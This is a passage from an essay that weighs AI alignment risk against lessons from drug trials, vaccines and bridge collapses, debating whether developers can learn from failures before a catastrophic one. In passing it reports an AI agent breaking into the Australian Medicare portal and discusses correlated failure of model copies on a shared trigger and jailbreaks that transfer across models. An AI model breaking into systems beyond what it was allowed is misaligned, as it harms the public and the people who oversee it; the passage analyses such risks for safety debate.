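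*Irretrievability* supports that objection with the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers knew the relevant physics and had learned from earlier probes. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked and built up over eleven months in space, a process that no test on Earth would have reproduced exactly. But examples like this are a case series, chosen because the missions failed. Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in spacecraft and nuclear reactors but never mention the spacecraft and reactors that worked. His criticism is fair, but even a low failure rate would be unacceptable if one failure could end humanity.

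The two sides are closer on some points than they appear. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get the first critical try right with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments beforehand. Christiano rejects the second claim. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The two sides still disagree about how well those lessons will transfer.

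Events in 2026 gave each side some support. The breaches at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal caused no catastrophe, which fits Barak's expectation of visible failures on the way. But OpenAI carried on after early warnings of the Hugging Face breach and took weeks to discover the Medicare one. Gradual release is useful only if developers notice failures and stop long enough to understand them.

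In a 2006 drug trial in London, doctors gave six healthy volunteers TGN1412, a drug that acts on the immune system, about ten minutes apart. That left too little time to see how the first man reacted before dosing the others. All six suffered organ failure but survived. British experts later recommended longer gaps between volunteers in the first trials of risky drugs.

AI developers also have to decide what should stop a release, whereas drug companies must show that a drug is safe before they can sell it. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's account of its approach, arguing that it biases OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

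### When every copy fails at once

Doctors learned from failures that harmed only some patients. Even with thalidomide, most people never took the drug, so doctors could compare those who had with those who had not. Harm from a widely used model could be much more correlated, because every copy has the same weights and may react to the same trigger.

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing seriously on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 copies will fail every day and the company will soon notice. If they all depend on one shared trigger, no copies will fail on most days, but all million will fail when the trigger appears. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second the company has a 74% chance of seeing no failures in the first 300 days (0.999³⁰⁰). The rule of three would understate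 the risk here because it treats every conversation as an independent test.

This weakens the comparison with drugs. The best reply is that copies do different work for different people, so they will rarely all encounter the same trigger, and a developer can release a model to a few users first. Customers can also use models from several companies, but that may protect them less than they expect, because even the models that Chang and colleagues pretrained on different text tended to fail on the same jailbreaks.

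### People who never agreed to the risk

Most of a drug's side effects fall on people who chose to take it, or whose doctors or parents chose for them. A model can harm people who have never used it, for example by helping someone make a weapon. Warning the user, as a drug label does, would not protect those people.

A few medical interventions put people other than the patient at risk without their consent. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread from vaccinated children to other people and, very rarely, regain the ability to paralyse. Health workers cannot get consent from everyone a child might meet, so governments accept the risk on the public's behalf. They do this because polio itself would paralyse far more people.

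The risk of vaccine-derived polio has also been hard to reverse. In 2016 countries stopped routine use of the vaccine component behind most of the outbreaks. But the virus kept circulating, partly because health workers had to use the same component to fight outbreaks. In 2020 vaccine-derived polio paralysed more than 1,000 people.

Governments could similarly decide which AI risks to accept, and OpenAI writes that societies will have to find democratic ways to make such trade-offs. This is a reasonable reply to the objection about consent, since governments already permit cars and power stations that endanger bystanders. But a government answers only to its own citizens, and Australians had no vote on how an American company tested the agent that broke into their Medicare portal.

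### Bridges that fell

Bridge building once depended much more on trial and error than it does now. The Romans had no mathematical theory of why an arch stands, but they built stone bridges that people still cross. In the fifteenth century, the Italian architect Leon Battista Alberti advised that the stones of an arch be at least a tenth as deep as the arch was wide. An explanation came only in the 1670s, when the English scientist Robert Hooke proposed one based on the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down. The old rules worked for large and small arches alike, because stone is so strong that an arch's stability depends mainly on its shape.

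Engineers working in iron and steel could not rely on those rules. In 1879 the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm and killed everyone on the train crossing it, about 75 people. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind. A government committee later recommended a wind pressure for railway bridge designers to allow for.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which opened in Washington State in July 1940, met the standards of its day. Its deck was very slender, with girders about half as deep, relative to the span, as those of the Golden Gate Bridge. The designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the way wind can make a light deck twist. People noticed the deck rising and falling even before the bridge opened, and engineers began testing a model to find a remedy. The bridge collapsed in November, before they could apply one. Engineers now routinely test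 models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

The calculations behind a modern bridge draw heavily on lessons from past collapses, and engineers can trust them most for bridges like those they have already built. Designing every part of a system also doesn't guarantee that its designers fully understand it. Barak observes that people wrote the tens of millions of lines of code in Microsoft Windows, yet still discover security flaws in it. Alignment may be closer to this kind of engineering than to the mature kind that the comparison to bridges suggests.

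The history of engineering does not refute Soares's argument, though, because engineers, like doctors, could learn from a failure and try again. No person died when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, investigators could study the wreckage, and a stiffer bridge opened on the site in 1950.
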